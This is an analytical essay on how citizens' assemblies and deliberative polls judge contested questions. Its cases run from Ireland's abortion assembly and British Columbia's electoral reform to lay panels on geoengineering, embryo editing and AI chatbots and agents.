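Since 1983 Ireland's constitution had given the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's, which ruled out abortion in nearly all cases. Between late 2016 and the spring of 2017, a citizens' assembly of 99 members and a chair spent five weekends on the subject. The members heard from doctors, lawyers and ethicists, and from women describing their own experiences.

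The members then voted in stages on whether to keep the constitutional provision as it stood, what should replace it, and when abortion should be lawful. A large majority rejected the existing provision. Almost all members agreed that abortion should be allowed when a woman's life was in danger. A smaller but still clear majority favoured allowing it without restriction as to reasons.

The separate ballots were sensible because some people who disapprove of most abortions also think a constitution is the wrong place to regulate them, and a single vote for or against abortion would have hidden that view. The results also showed where members disagreed, which a Danish consensus report would probably have played down.

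Expert evidence is less useful here than it was in British Columbia. Doctors can say how a legal ban affects the treatment of a miscarriage, and lawyers can explain what a parliament may do if the provision is repealed, but neither can tell members what moral status a fetus has. Ethicists can set out the arguments on that question, but more facts would not resolve their disagreements.

Personal testimony is harder to assess. A woman who travelled abroad for an abortion can give members relevant information about how the law affected her. But members may give moving stories more weight than they deserve, and an opponent of abortion could object that the fetus cannot testify. The best approach is probably to hear from women who made different choices and to give the competing moral arguments as much time as the testimony.

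It is also hard to check whether members' votes matched their values. A member could believe that life has full moral worth from conception and still vote for unrestricted abortion because she thinks criminalising abortion does more harm than good. A researcher would have to ask about that belief too before calling her vote inconsistent with her values.

The ballots recorded members' views only at the end of deliberation. Without an earlier survey and a control group, the result could reflect the evidence, the discussion or views that members already held. The last is a serious possibility because Irish opinion had been shifting for years.

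### What a referendum can check

In May 2018 Irish voters removed the constitutional ban on abortion by roughly two to one. Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, counts this among the cases in which citizens' assemblies influenced national policy. The vote shows that the assembly's view on the main question was close to the public's. This suggests that its membership was not badly skewed, since a skewed group would probably have diverged more. But the vote cannot show that members reasoned well, because the assembly and the public would also have agreed if both had kept their old opinions.

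British Columbia shows how unstable this check can be. STV needed 60% of the provincial vote and a majority in 60% of the districts. In May 2005 it won a majority in 77 of the 79 districts but only 57.7% of the vote, so it failed. When the government held another referendum on the same recommendation in 2009, support fell to 39%. The assembly's reasons were no better or worse than in 2005, so something else must have caused the drop of nearly 19 points. By 2009 the strange elections of 1996 and 2001 were further in the past, and the government had promised public money for campaigns on both sides.

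In two polls shortly before the 2005 referendum, two-thirds of respondents knew little or nothing about it. Research that French summarises found that a larger group of supporters needed to know that the assembly's members were ordinary people who had deliberated fairly, while a smaller group needed to know that the members were competent. Many people in both groups could support STV without understanding it.

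Fournier and colleagues blame the referendum defeats largely on this lack of information. Better-informed voters were more favourable, and their simulation suggested that the reforms would have done much better if all voters had been equally well informed. French replies that people who already disliked the old system may have been more inclined to read about the alternatives. If so, informing everyone else would not have had the same effect. Only an experiment that informed a randomly chosen group of voters could settle the question.

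A referendum may not test what the assembly proposed. Ireland's assembly on gender equality recommended replacing the constitutional clause on women's duties in the home with a commitment to support care, and widening the constitution's definition of the family. The government changed the wording before putting two amendments to a referendum in March 2024, and voters decisively rejected both. Some opponents disliked the aim, while others thought the new text was vague or the promise to carers too weak. The result is therefore poor evidence of what the public would have thought of the assembly's version.

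Fort Collins, Colorado, was recently unable to agree on how to use 165 acres of public land where a stadium had stood. The council convened 20 residents chosen by lottery, who deliberated for 30 hours over two weekends and recommended a mixture of recreation, restored habitat, outdoor learning and cultural space. Campaigners who wanted a single use collected enough signatures to force a public vote, and the council put the assembly's plan on the same ballot. According to Lukensmeyer, 67% of voters supported the assembly's plan and 45% supported the alternative.

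Lukensmeyer, who founded an organisation that ran large public deliberations, reads this as evidence that voters trusted the deliberative process. But they may have liked the plan itself, which offered something to walkers, conservationists and families. The two figures add up to 112%, so if nearly everyone voted on both measures, at least 12% supported both. The vote shows that 20 people had found a proposal most of the city could accept after years of quarrelling, though a competent planner might have found the same one.

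### Do the members still think like the public?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving such assemblies authority over everyone else. An assembly claims to speak for the public because its members resemble the public, but by the end they have learned a great deal and changed their minds, while the public has not. Someone who disagrees with the result can't assume that she would have been persuaded, since she might have ended up in the minority. Accepting it simply because the members were once like her would be blind deference.

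British Columbia gives the objection some support. Most speakers at the public hearings who backed a particular alternative wanted MMP, but the members chose STV. The political scientist Hilary Pearse, quoted by French, found that members felt increasingly distant from other residents, and that their expertise gave them the confidence to set aside an apparent public preference. French remarks that legislators and other elites feel much the same when they listen to the public. But the hearings were a poor measure of public opinion. A nurses' union and the Green Party's campaign sent speakers to several hearings with the same presentation, and members lost patience when those speakers could not answer questions about it.

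Fishkin would reply that deliberation is meant to produce this difference, since a panel that still thought as the public does would add nothing to an ordinary poll. On this view, the panel's conclusions give everyone else a reason to reconsider. This is a good argument for using panels to advise, but it holds only if a panel with different members and teachers would have reached a similar result. The Texas polls give some reason to expect this for the direction in which opinions move, but less for which option ranks first.

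The political theorist Hélène Landemore defends a larger role for assemblies. She argues that in any large democracy most people must let others decide most things, and that elected politicians also learn more than their voters and drift away from them. A lottery at least gives everyone an equal chance of a seat, and an assembly can stay open to the public through hearings, published reasons and referendums. Her argument answers the charge that assemblies are uniquely undemocratic, but it doesn't show that their decisions are sound, because an assembly chosen by a fair lottery can still be badly briefed.

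Fournier and colleagues suggest narrowing the gap by keeping assemblies in existence after they report, so that members can explain their reasoning to voters. Many of British Columbia's members did this unpaid. French objects that a government could hardly fund one side of a referendum, and that a paid campaigning role would attract aspiring politicians to the lottery. Paying members to answer questions and giving the other side equal help would address the first objection better than the second.

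Pearse also reports that British Columbia's members thought they could reject the system most speakers wanted as long as their own choice served the values people had expressed at the hearings. That standard is reasonable for electoral systems, where people may broadly agree on what they want from a system but know little about which one provides it. It would not have worked for abortion, because the public disagreed about the values themselves. In that case, an assembly can tell people on both sides which arguments its members found persuasive, but it cannot claim to have found a better way of getting what everyone already wanted.

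## How do lay people judge technologies whose effects experts do not yet know?

Lecturers at British Columbia's citizens' assembly could explain how the single transferable vote turns votes into seats because other places had used it for decades. No expert can tell a panel what a technology will do if nobody has built it yet, or tried it on people or the climate. Lay panels have considered several such technologies, and they usually approve of research, on conditions about its purpose, who benefits, who controls it and whether anyone can stop it. Conditional approval may be a sensible response when nobody can predict the outcome, or it may be what careful people say about anything new.

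### Six panels on human enhancement

In March 2008 American researchers held the National Citizens' Technology Forum, on ways of enhancing human abilities with nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules), biotechnology, computing and brain science. Six universities, from New Hampshire to California, advertised for volunteers and assembled panels totalling 74 members (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston 2008, *National Citizens' Technology Forum*). Each panel met for a weekend. Members from all six panels then joined nine two-hour online sessions, some with experts, and each panel met for a second weekend to write a report all its members could accept.

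Most of the products did not exist, so the 61-page briefing included fictional scenes that scientists had checked for plausibility. In one, a brain implant feeds its owner information overnight. In another, a company tracks people through a city by analysing the DNA in sewage. The scenes gave panellists something concrete to judge, but they also suggested what to worry about.

All six panels doubted that existing regulation was adequate, though some wanted a new agency and others a stronger Food and Drug Administration. All six also wanted the public to be better informed. Five asked for fair access, safety monitoring, and priority for treating disease over enhancing healthy people. Four wanted ethicists to have a formal role, and four wanted privacy protected. Only three raised military uses, environmental damage or the right to refuse an enhancement.

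The panels therefore differed mainly in what they mentioned, and a panel that did not mention military uses had not necessarily dismissed them. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than six independent verdicts would be, because the panels had the same briefing and heard each other's concerns online.

Panellists' average score on six factual questions rose from 4.0 to 5.3. But one question was about the meaning of "transhumanist", and Cobb (2011), in *Creating informed public opinion*, found that the scores did not explain people's opinions or how they changed. Since nobody knew the consequences, panellists needed to understand which claims scientists had established and which were guesses, and a quiz could have tested that.

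Cobb also reports what panellists thought of five hypothetical applications.

| Application | Support before | Support after | Opposition before | Opposition after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implants that detect disease early | 89% | 89% | 1% | 3% |
| Bionic eyes that magnify and zoom | 32% | 29% | 14% | 36% |
| Feeding information to the brain during sleep | 37% | 26% | 27% | 40% |
| Drugs that prevent prisoners from escaping | 34% | 26% | 41% | 51% |
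| Sending information directly from one brain to another | 31% | 11% | 30% | 51% |

Panellists continued to support the new device with a medical purpose and became more opposed to the others, although the shift in opinion on the one involving prisoners could be due to chance.

Two questions about enhancement in general gave opposite results, so the apparent effect of deliberation on optimism depends on which one is reported. The share of panellists who were at least somewhat certain that the benefits would exceed the risks fell from 82% to 66%. On a differently worded question, the share who expected more benefit than risk rose from 23% to 46%. That question offered "no opinion" as an answer, which 55% chose before deliberation and only 3% afterwards. Among people who had an opinion, the share expecting more benefit fell from 51% to 47%, while the share expecting more risk rose from 13%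 to 29%.

The forum had no control group, and only 9% of its members were Republicans, compared with 27% of the population. Cobb found little sign of group polarization, but he points out that people may feel little pressure to conform on a subject they have never cared about.

### Dimming the sun

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate on a large scale to counteract global warming. Some methods would remove carbon dioxide from the air, while others, known as solar geoengineering, would reflect sunlight back into space. In 2010 Britain's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) commissioned a public dialogue on nine methods. Ipsos' *Experiment Earth?* (2010) describes how 85 people in Cardiff, Birmingham and Cornwall met for two full days, a week apart, with scientists at their tables.

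| Method | Type | Support after day one | Support after day two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting forests | Removes carbon dioxide | 93% | 91% |
| Capturing carbon dioxide from the air with machines | Removes carbon dioxide | 61% | 82% |
| Biochar (turning plant matter into charcoal and burying it) | Removes carbon dioxide | 66% | 78% |
| Whitening clouds | Reflects sunlight | 40% | 41% |
| Sulphate particles in the upper atmosphere | Reflects sunlight | 21% | 28% |
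| Fertilising the ocean with iron | Removes carbon dioxide | 31% | 18% |
| White roofs | Reflects sunlight | 29% | 17% |
| Adding lime to the ocean | Removes carbon dioxide | 23% | 13% |
| Mirrors in space | Reflects sunlight | 13% | 13% |

Only the rise for air capture was larger than chance would explain. Participants liked it because people could do it locally, keep it under control and proceed without an international agreement.

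Participants proposed seven questions to ask about any geoengineering research. Would it undermine efforts to cut emissions? Does it work with natural processes? Can scientists control it? Can they reverse it? Is it worth the cost? When should it happen? Can governments regulate it fairly, with poorer countries having a say? Participants wanted research to proceed in small stages so that scientists could "switch off" a project that went wrong.

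Some of their preferences rested on mistakes. Most participants thought of forests and biochar as natural and did not fully understand how much land either would need, even after scientists had explained it. Some never understood that reflecting sunlight is not meant to remove carbon dioxide. A smaller group that met again and discussed land use became less keen on forests and biochar and slightly more open to the ocean methods. The group met at the National Oceanography Centre, and Ipsos acknowledges that the venue and the scientists present may have affected the result.

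The organisers also ruled out detailed discussion of how to cut emissions, so participants could not properly compare geoengineering with the main alternative. Bellamy (2014) criticised surveys and interviews about geoengineering for framing it in ways that excluded other perspectives, and his criticism applies to this dialogue too. He favoured deliberative methods that let people appraise the options more broadly.

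Macnaghten and Szerszynski tried to avoid the scientists' framing altogether in the seven three-hour focus groups they ran in December 2011 for *Living the Global Social Experiment*. They kept technical experts out of the room because lay people may defer to experts' view of what the issue is. They recruited people to discuss "global issues" and introduced geoengineering only after 70 minutes. Their materials covered campaigners' objections and the history of attempts to control the weather, including for military purposes.

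*Living the Global Social Experiment of Geoengineering*, published in Global Policy, reports that these participants were put off by the prospect of solar geoengineering as a new kind of global experiment. NERC's participants responded more favourably to research. But the design replaced one influence with another, since people who have just read about military weather control will naturally think about misuse. The moderators also grouped people by shared background, such as engineers or mothers of young children, which lost some of the protection that mixed groups provide.

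The two researchers nevertheless argue convincingly that even the intended effect of solar geoengineering is uncertain, because it aims to change a statistical average, the global temperature, in a chaotic system. With most technologies, only the side effects are unpredictable. Using solar geoengineering would therefore always be partly an experiment, and small trials beforehand could not remove the uncertainty.

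In 2025 NERC commissioned another dialogue, this time only on solar geoengineering. It was also funding £10.5 million of computer modelling on the subject. Hopkins Van Mil's *Solar radiation modification* (2026) reports that 52 people deliberated for more than 17 hours and heard 19 specialists. Some of the specialists publicly opposed the research, according to Noble's *Broad support for SRM research within bounds, report finds* (2026). UKRI's *Public dialogue explores solar radiation modification research* explains that the organisers took account of people's attitudes to climate change when recruiting participants.

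Many participants strongly supported modelling and some supported small outdoor experiments, but there was little support for large experiments or for deployment, except as a last resort. They agreed on six principles:

- do no harm to people or the environment;
- do not distract from cutting emissions;
- govern research globally and fairly;
- inform and involve the public;
- put the public good and future generations first;
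- be transparent and accountable.

They disagreed about whether to bar private companies from the research.

The two dialogues were held fifteen years apart with different participants and contractors, but participants in both supported research on the condition that it did not weaken efforts to cut emissions and that countries governed it together. This is fairly good evidence that the result does not depend on which people take part, though both dialogues had the same sponsor. It is less clear how much these conditions would allow. Many of the 2025 participants wanted global governance in place before any field trial or deployment, but they also thought global agreement on deployment was close to impossible. Their conditional support therefore amounts to a refusal of deployment, which officials could easily miss if they read only that support was "conditional".

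### Editing embryos

An edit to an embryo's genes can pass to later generations, and nobody has yet observed an edited person over a whole lifetime. In September 2022 a British citizens' jury spent four days near Cambridge discussing the subject. All 21 members had personal experience of genetic disease, according to Wellcome Connecting Science's *UK Citizens Jury on Genome Editing*.

The University of Cambridge's *Should we allow genome editing of human embryos?* reports that the UK citizens' jury voted in favour and made 15 recommendations about transparency, inclusivity and equal access to treatment. The vote was more cautious than it sounds, because the question was whether there were "any circumstances" in which a government "should consider" changing the law to allow editing for serious genetic conditions (Wellcome Connecting Science, *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo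 Editing*, 2023). A juror could think editing far too dangerous today and still vote yes.

Patients know what it is like to live with an inherited disease, which most geneticists do not. But they also have more to gain from a treatment than other people, so their vote cannot show what the wider public would decide.

The earlier Australian jury on genome editing raised its score on the Deliberative Reason Index, so people can connect their conclusions to their reasons even when the facts are incomplete. The Australian and British juries are not independent tests, however, because Costa, Patch and colleagues based part of the British briefing on the Australian one (*UK citizens' jury on genome editing Handbook*, 2022).

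The British jury was part of a larger plan for a global citizens' assembly, which Dryzek, Nicol and colleagues (2020) proposed in the journal *Science*. The assembly would hear experts and advocates for a week or more, and an advisory committee would keep the information balanced. The Conversation's *Why we need a global citizens' assembly on gene editing* gives its size as at least 100 people from all over the world. The suggested opening question was whether there should be global principles for regulating genome editing. Nicol, a law professor, did not think the assembly should decide whether to prohibit edits that people can inherit. Members would thus have judged how to govern the technology without deciding whether anyone should use it.

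National juries went ahead, but the global assembly does not seem to have met. In *Toward a Global Deliberative System for Genome Editing*, Dryzek (2025) concludes from recent juries and assemblies that random selection does not necessarily produce a representative or transformative conversation. He recommends more group building and training, recruiting people with a stake in the subject, and giving extra places to people with marginal views. These changes should bring more considerations into the discussion. But deliberately over-representing some views makes the final vote harder to interpret, because the vote cannot show how common those views are.

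### Good judgment, or caution about anything new?

There is a good argument for conditional approval when nobody knows what a technology's effects will be. Suppose that a technology will bring either a benefit of 100 or a loss of 100, that its use cannot be undone, and that a safe trial costing 10 would reveal which it will bring. If the probability of a benefit is *p*, using the technology at once is worth 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 200*p* − 100, on average. Running the trial first and going ahead only if the result is good is worth 100*p* − 10. The trial is better than immediate use whenever *p* is below 0.9, and better than doing nothing whenever *p* is above 0.1, so a panel can sensibly choose it knowing only that *p* lies between those values.

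This is roughly what participants meant by small stages and reversibility. But the argument holds only if a trial can be both safe and informative, and Macnaghten and Szerszynski doubt that this is possible for solar geoengineering. Stopping also gets harder with time, because if countries reflected sunlight for decades while greenhouse gases built up, switching the system off would cause very rapid warming. Requiring small, reversible stages works well for a medical implant but may protect people much less from the risks of solar geoengineering.

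The reason to think participants were merely being cautious is that their conditions transfer so easily from one technology to another. Apart from the one about emissions, the six principles of 2025 could go into a report on embryo editing almost unchanged, and most would have suited the Danish panels on gene technology. Participants considered all six important and ranked none above the rest. People who are really weighing a decision usually find that some of their demands conflict. For example, if warming became severe and governments could not agree, participants would have to choose between preventing harm and waiting for global governance.

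However, 89% of participants supported one enhancement and 11% another, while 91% supported planting forests and 13% supported space mirrors, which suggests that they were not wary of everything new. These differences are weaker evidence of careful judgment, because support for disease-detecting implants was just as high before deliberation, and a simple preference for whatever seems medical or natural would produce much the same ranking.

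Participants may also have given conditional answers because of what organisers asked for. Ipsos's facilitators set out to draw participants' underlying principles from the discussion. CSPO (2019), a research centre at Arizona State University, designed its American forums on solar geoengineering research to explore trust, transparency, consent and safety. People who spend two days on such themes will naturally answer with conditions. *Public perceptions of geoengineering research governance* objects that earlier exercises favoured consensual discussion, which may have encouraged conditional answers, as it may have done in Denmark.

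Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by randomly assigning similar panels to briefings that differ in one fact, such as whether a technology's effects wear off within a month or last for a century. Panels that judge carefully should set different conditions, while panels that are simply cautious would set much the same ones. Another panel could consider a technology with small, local and easily reversible effects. If it also demanded international oversight, that would suggest the demand is habitual. A control group could write down its conditions without a briefing, which would show how many conditions people already have in mind before they are briefed.

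We would learn most from seeing how people respond once their conditions are met. If their approval depended on those conditions, it should grow, whereas people who are uneasy about the technology itself will probably think of new conditions. NERC's modelling projects run until 2030, and their results should answer some of the 2025 participants' questions. NERC could invite the same 52 people back, show them the results and ask whether they would now allow the next step.

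## What have lay panels concluded about AI?

Lay panels have mostly accepted AI with conditions, much as they accepted research on geoengineering. Members wanted companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine, to ask before using personal data, and to keep a human in charge of serious decisions. Many members had already used AI, which gave them an advantage over people judging an untried technology such as space mirrors. Far fewer understood how AI works. The organisers mostly asked about products that were already on sale or soon would be.

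### What may a chatbot do without asking?

In October 2023 Meta held a deliberative poll on chatbots with Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University. Over a weekend, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States met by video in separate national events to consider 38 proposals. Software moderated the small groups, giving people turns to speak and prompting those who stayed silent.

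According to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), the polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,000 members of its survey panels, and a third of them were interested in taking part. The organisers invited most of those interested and assigned the rest to a control group, 1,108 of whom answered both surveys. Drawing the controls from the volunteers reduces the self-selection that affected the European poll of 2009, but does not remove it, because only 39% of the people invited took part, while 74% of the controls answered the second survey.

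One proposal would let a chatbot use people's past conversations to improve its service without telling them. The table shows how average support changed on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change among participants | −1.06 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.97 |
| Change in the control group | +0.09 | −0.45 | −0.21 | −0.37 |
| Difference | −1.15 | −0.46 | −0.49 | −0.60 |

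In Germany, support also fell half as much among people who had not attended, and chance could explain the rest of the fall. In the other three countries, the weekend event probably turned people against the practice. Most participants accepted it if the chatbot's makers told users about it and let them see and delete their history. Support under these conditions rose from between 67% and 78% to between 78% and 88%, so the event mainly strengthened a view that most participants already held.

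People agreed less on what openness requires in practice. When participants chose how often a chatbot should remind users that it is a machine, the most popular option in every country was telling them once, when they register, but it never won a majority (39% to 49%). American support for a reminder with every answer fell from 34% to 19%, perhaps because people had thought about how tiresome it would be.

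Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls on 36 proposals in each of the four countries, for a total of 144 comparisons. They found 30 significant differences, including 11 in Spain and only four in the United States. Chance alone would produce about seven in total, so the forum changed some opinions.

Unlike in the Texas electricity polls, deliberation sometimes moved opinions in opposite directions in different countries. Support for chatbots that present international organisations' views, even where these conflict with local ones, fell in Brazil and rose in Spain. A second difference, on using a chatbot's help in a relationship without telling the other person, is probably not real. Compared with the control groups, support fell in Brazil and rose in Germany, but the German participants' support barely changed (3.16 to 3.04). The apparent rise comes from a fall in the German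 control group, from 3.88 to 3.31. Subtracting a control group's change is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without deliberation, and in Germany they already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the event.

### Users and non-users

About 60% of participants had used ChatGPT or something similar before the forum. Where their views differed, non-users were generally more cautious. The gaps were widest in the United States, where support for letting people use chatbots however they like, including for romantic relationships, was 20 to 30 percentage points higher among users. Most gaps narrowed a little over the weekend as the two groups moved towards each other. Views on chatbots that may give offensive answers were an exception. In Brazil, non-users turned against these chatbots even with a warning, and in Spain the two groups moved slightly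 apart.

The narrowing is encouraging if it means that enthusiasts gave more weight to the risks and sceptics gave more weight to the benefits. It is unlikely to come from people's tendency to give milder answers the second time, because Chang and colleagues grouped participants by experience rather than opinion. Curiosity is a more plausible explanation, since the share who had tried a chatbot rose by 7 to 12 points between the two surveys. Some non-users may have changed their minds while using one rather than during the discussion.

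Participants learned something about the technology, but not much. The share of German participants who knew what it means when a chatbot "hallucinates", or makes things up, rose from 40% to 60%, and the share of Brazilian participants rose from 25% to 33%. After the weekend, fewer than half of the participants in each country could identify an accurate definition of how chatbots work, and only 24% of American participants knew what kind of data developers train them on. People don't need this knowledge to decide whether a company may secretly reuse their conversations, but it matters more for the proposals about sources, because a chatbot can repeat the biases in its training data whichever organisation it cites.

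### Who has the last word?

An AI agent acts for its user, for example by booking a flight or making a payment. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in a deliberative poll on how such agents should behave. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to these uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. They also preferred agents to ask users about their cultural norms rather than infer them from location or language, the alternative described in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026).

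Final approval protects a user only if she can judge what she is approving. A user who checks the date and price before an agent books her flight has real control, but she may have little over a complicated investment that she approves because the agent recommends it. The safeguard therefore works best for the simple tasks that participants already accepted, and less well for the risky tasks that made them want it. Organisers could let members try an agent that makes occasional mistakes, count how many they catch, and then ask them whether approval is enough.

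A user's approval also doesn't help people when someone else, such as an employer or landlord, uses AI to make decisions about them. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a national deliberative poll on this problem, held a month earlier. In the poll, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in Colorado's Consumer AI Act, which dealt with algorithms that make predictions about people and help to decide their cases. Participants considered the use of these algorithms in work, health care and housing, and the legal duties of the companies that develop or use them.

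The control groups had 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado. On a question that divides people evenly, chance alone could make the final answers of two groups as small as Colorado's differ by up to about 18 percentage points, compared with about nine for the national groups. Researchers could therefore detect only large effects in Colorado, unless they also use each person's earlier answers to reduce the error.

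Colorado replaced the law before it could take effect as written, after industry had criticised it and legislators had postponed it from February to June 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). Advice on detailed AI rules can go out of date within months.

Belgium's organisers tried to avoid this problem. Their panel met over three weekends between February and April 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the Council of the EU. They invited 16,200 people and used a lottery with quotas to choose 60 of the 1,170 who accepted. According to the presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, the organisers asked for a vision of how AI should develop because recommendations on technical details could quickly become obsolete. They also left out detailed teaching on how the technology works, on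 the grounds that citizens' expertise is "social and human, not technological". The members seem to have disagreed, since in one of their nine messages they call it essential that people understand where an AI system's data comes from and how developers train it.

In another message, members called for a "human in the loop". They wanted people to take part throughout a decision that involves AI, not only at the end. This is more demanding than the approval that satisfied participants in the forum on agents. In medicine, they thought doctors should stay involved from start to finish, although some added that AI could make diagnoses more objective. On defence, they accepted that a machine might make the decision, provided humans controlled the data it used and remained responsible for the result. They hoped machines would hit targets more accurately and so reduce collateral damage.

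This is a weaker safeguard for a decision that can kill, yet the panel approved the whole message almost unanimously. People can easily agree on a phrase such as "human in the loop" because they can mean different things by it. Concrete cases make those differences harder to overlook. A citizens' jury in Brussels considered an imagined AI that allocates electricity during a shortage, when power sent to a factory is unavailable to households and a human may not have time to approve each decision.

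### What became of the Swiss worry about uncontrollable AI?

In November 2025, the AI Center of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held a four-day citizens' assembly with the University of Geneva. It first sent a questionnaire to 7,000 randomly chosen residents of French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 who answered, 177 offered to attend, and a lottery weighted by age, sex, education and political position selected 40 of them.

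In the survey, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 59% were that concerned about job losses (EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026)). Respondents could also name up to two priorities for Swiss policy. Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21% of the choices, about the same as ethical guidelines and transparency, while data protection received 36%.

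The assembly's proposals hardly address what AI systems may do on their own or how powerful they may become, and none would restrict either. The EPFL AI Center counts 20 proposals, although its English text lists 19. They include a federal office for AI, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, stronger copyright and a task force against cybercrime. The federal office, or a proposed independent body to audit ethical compliance, could take up these questions, but the proposals don't require it.

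Members did address control in the preamble, which summarises their closing remarks. It calls for limits on AI systems' capacity to make decisions on their own and describes AI as a "good servant, bad master". It does not specify which decisions the limits should cover or who would enforce them.

Members may have had sensible reasons for this. Much of the most powerful AI comes from abroad, and they were looking for actions that Swiss authorities and organisations could take. They also cut eight groups of issues to five, with a few proposals each, so they had to leave some concerns out. Or they may have become less worried as they learned more.

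But the testimony may also have steered members towards other subjects. Marcel Salathé, an EPFL professor and one of the organisers, gave the opening lecture, on the history of AI, how it works, the data, computing power and energy it needs, open models and Swiss projects. He spoke again the next day. Two members of parliament then discussed digital sovereignty, governance, data security and regulation. Loss of control was not among the listed topics, and members heard no witnesses with opposing views on it. When organisers' own survey shows that most people share a worry, they could invite two experts who disagree about it.

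In one proposal, the panel called for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL first among its examples. Members may well have supported this on its merits, since 57% of survey respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% who trusted technology companies. But the panel met at a research centre and heard its main lecture from one of the centre's professors, so it was poorly placed to judge whether the university needed more money. Participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, which suggests that they noticed little bias, but they may have missed some.

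### Reassured in Belgium, alarmed at Harvard

People usually leave these events more favourable to AI than when they arrived. In Belgium, average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. The Swiss members also reported a more favourable view at the end. In Meta's chatbot forum, the share of participants who thought AI has a positive impact rose in all four countries, by 4 to 9 percentage points. None of these figures is adjusted for changes in opinion among people who did not attend.

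It is also hard to say whether people were right to be reassured. The Belgian panel spent much of its first day watching demonstrations of 15 AI applications, which naturally show what the technology does well. By the end, members had almost stopped believing that AI threatens employment, with average agreement falling from 2.9 to 1.5. Yet they approved a text containing warnings about rising unemployment, lost pay and a threat to many professions. Perhaps they expected good policy to prevent these harms, or perhaps most of them had left the chapter on work to the members who drafted it.

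An event at Harvard University in March 2026 had the opposite effect. Kestin and Soares (2026) describe it in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, spoke for about 13 minutes on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then took questions from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, for 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13.

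Before and after the event, audience members estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if companies develop it largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose between broad ranges and the two figures are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 did not change their answer.

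| Had heard or read about the arguments before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One further person had heard nothing at all.)

This was not a mini-public. The audience was not drawn by lot, and people who go to hear a talk with that title are unusual. Their median answer before the talk was 50%, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Participants had no balanced briefing, small-group discussion or second witness. Kestin, the moderator, raised objections, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing, but this doesn't replace an expert who believes the objections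 and can answer the speaker's reply. There was no control group, and the speaker and moderator measured the effect themselves.

The table still shows that, as in New Haven, those who knew the arguments least changed their views most. Their confidence also rose most. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher estimates and greater confidence as a sign that people had updated their beliefs, but it could equally be a sign that they had heard one side from a skilled advocate. Greater confidence after an hour with one main witness is not evidence that they understood the dispute.

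The experts probably reacted differently. If they had been as likely to move up as the whole audience, about one in three, there would have been only a 2% chance that none of the ten did. They may have known good replies to Soares, or they may have heard his case before and already taken it into account. A sample of ten self-described experts can't show which explanation is right. The audience also rated their prior familiarity only after the event, and someone who has just heard a striking new argument may decide that she knew less beforehand than she had thought.

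The Belgian and Harvard results are compatible, since a person can trust today's AI more and also fear future systems more. Together they suggest that newcomers' views of AI depend a good deal on which part of the subject the organisers show them first. Most members of an AI panel would be new to the arguments about extreme risks, so the panel needs opposing witnesses on them even more than the Scottish juries did on wind farms.

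### Who pays, and who chooses the questions?

Companies sponsored several of the AI forums and influenced what participants discussed. Meta chose the four countries for the chatbot forum, all of which have many Meta users. It also worked with Stanford on a later forum about AI in wearable devices, with 300 American and 250 Indian participants (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables*). The forum on agents involved Meta, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The companies wanted feedback on questions the industry was already considering, according to the lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*.

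The main danger is that a sponsor will leave out inconvenient questions, more than that it will falsify the answers. The chatbot forum covered 12 topics, all about how a chatbot should behave. None dealt with whether companies were releasing chatbots too quickly, or who should pay when one causes harm. According to Meta, the guiding questions of the agents forum were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Both are based on the assumption that companies will build agents and people will use them. A participant who thought society should wait could support stricter safeguards, but could not easily make waiting an option.

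The organisers reply that large companies are leading the development of AI anyway. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* warns that ordinary people's concerns may otherwise lose out to competition and profit. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that advised the agents forum, argues in *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* that companies are making choices about autonomy and oversight by default, and that laboratories should not make them alone. The organisers also point to their safeguards. An advisory committee vetted the chatbot briefing, and academics and civil society groups vetted the one on agents.

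This is a good case for consulting the public, and the results were not simply what a sponsor would want. After deliberating, about half or more of the participants in each country opposed the secret use of past conversations, a practice a company might have found profitable. But vetting a briefing for balance doesn't help if the agenda leaves out the important question. The Collective Intelligence Project also advised the agents forum and helped vet its materials, so the vetting was not fully independent.

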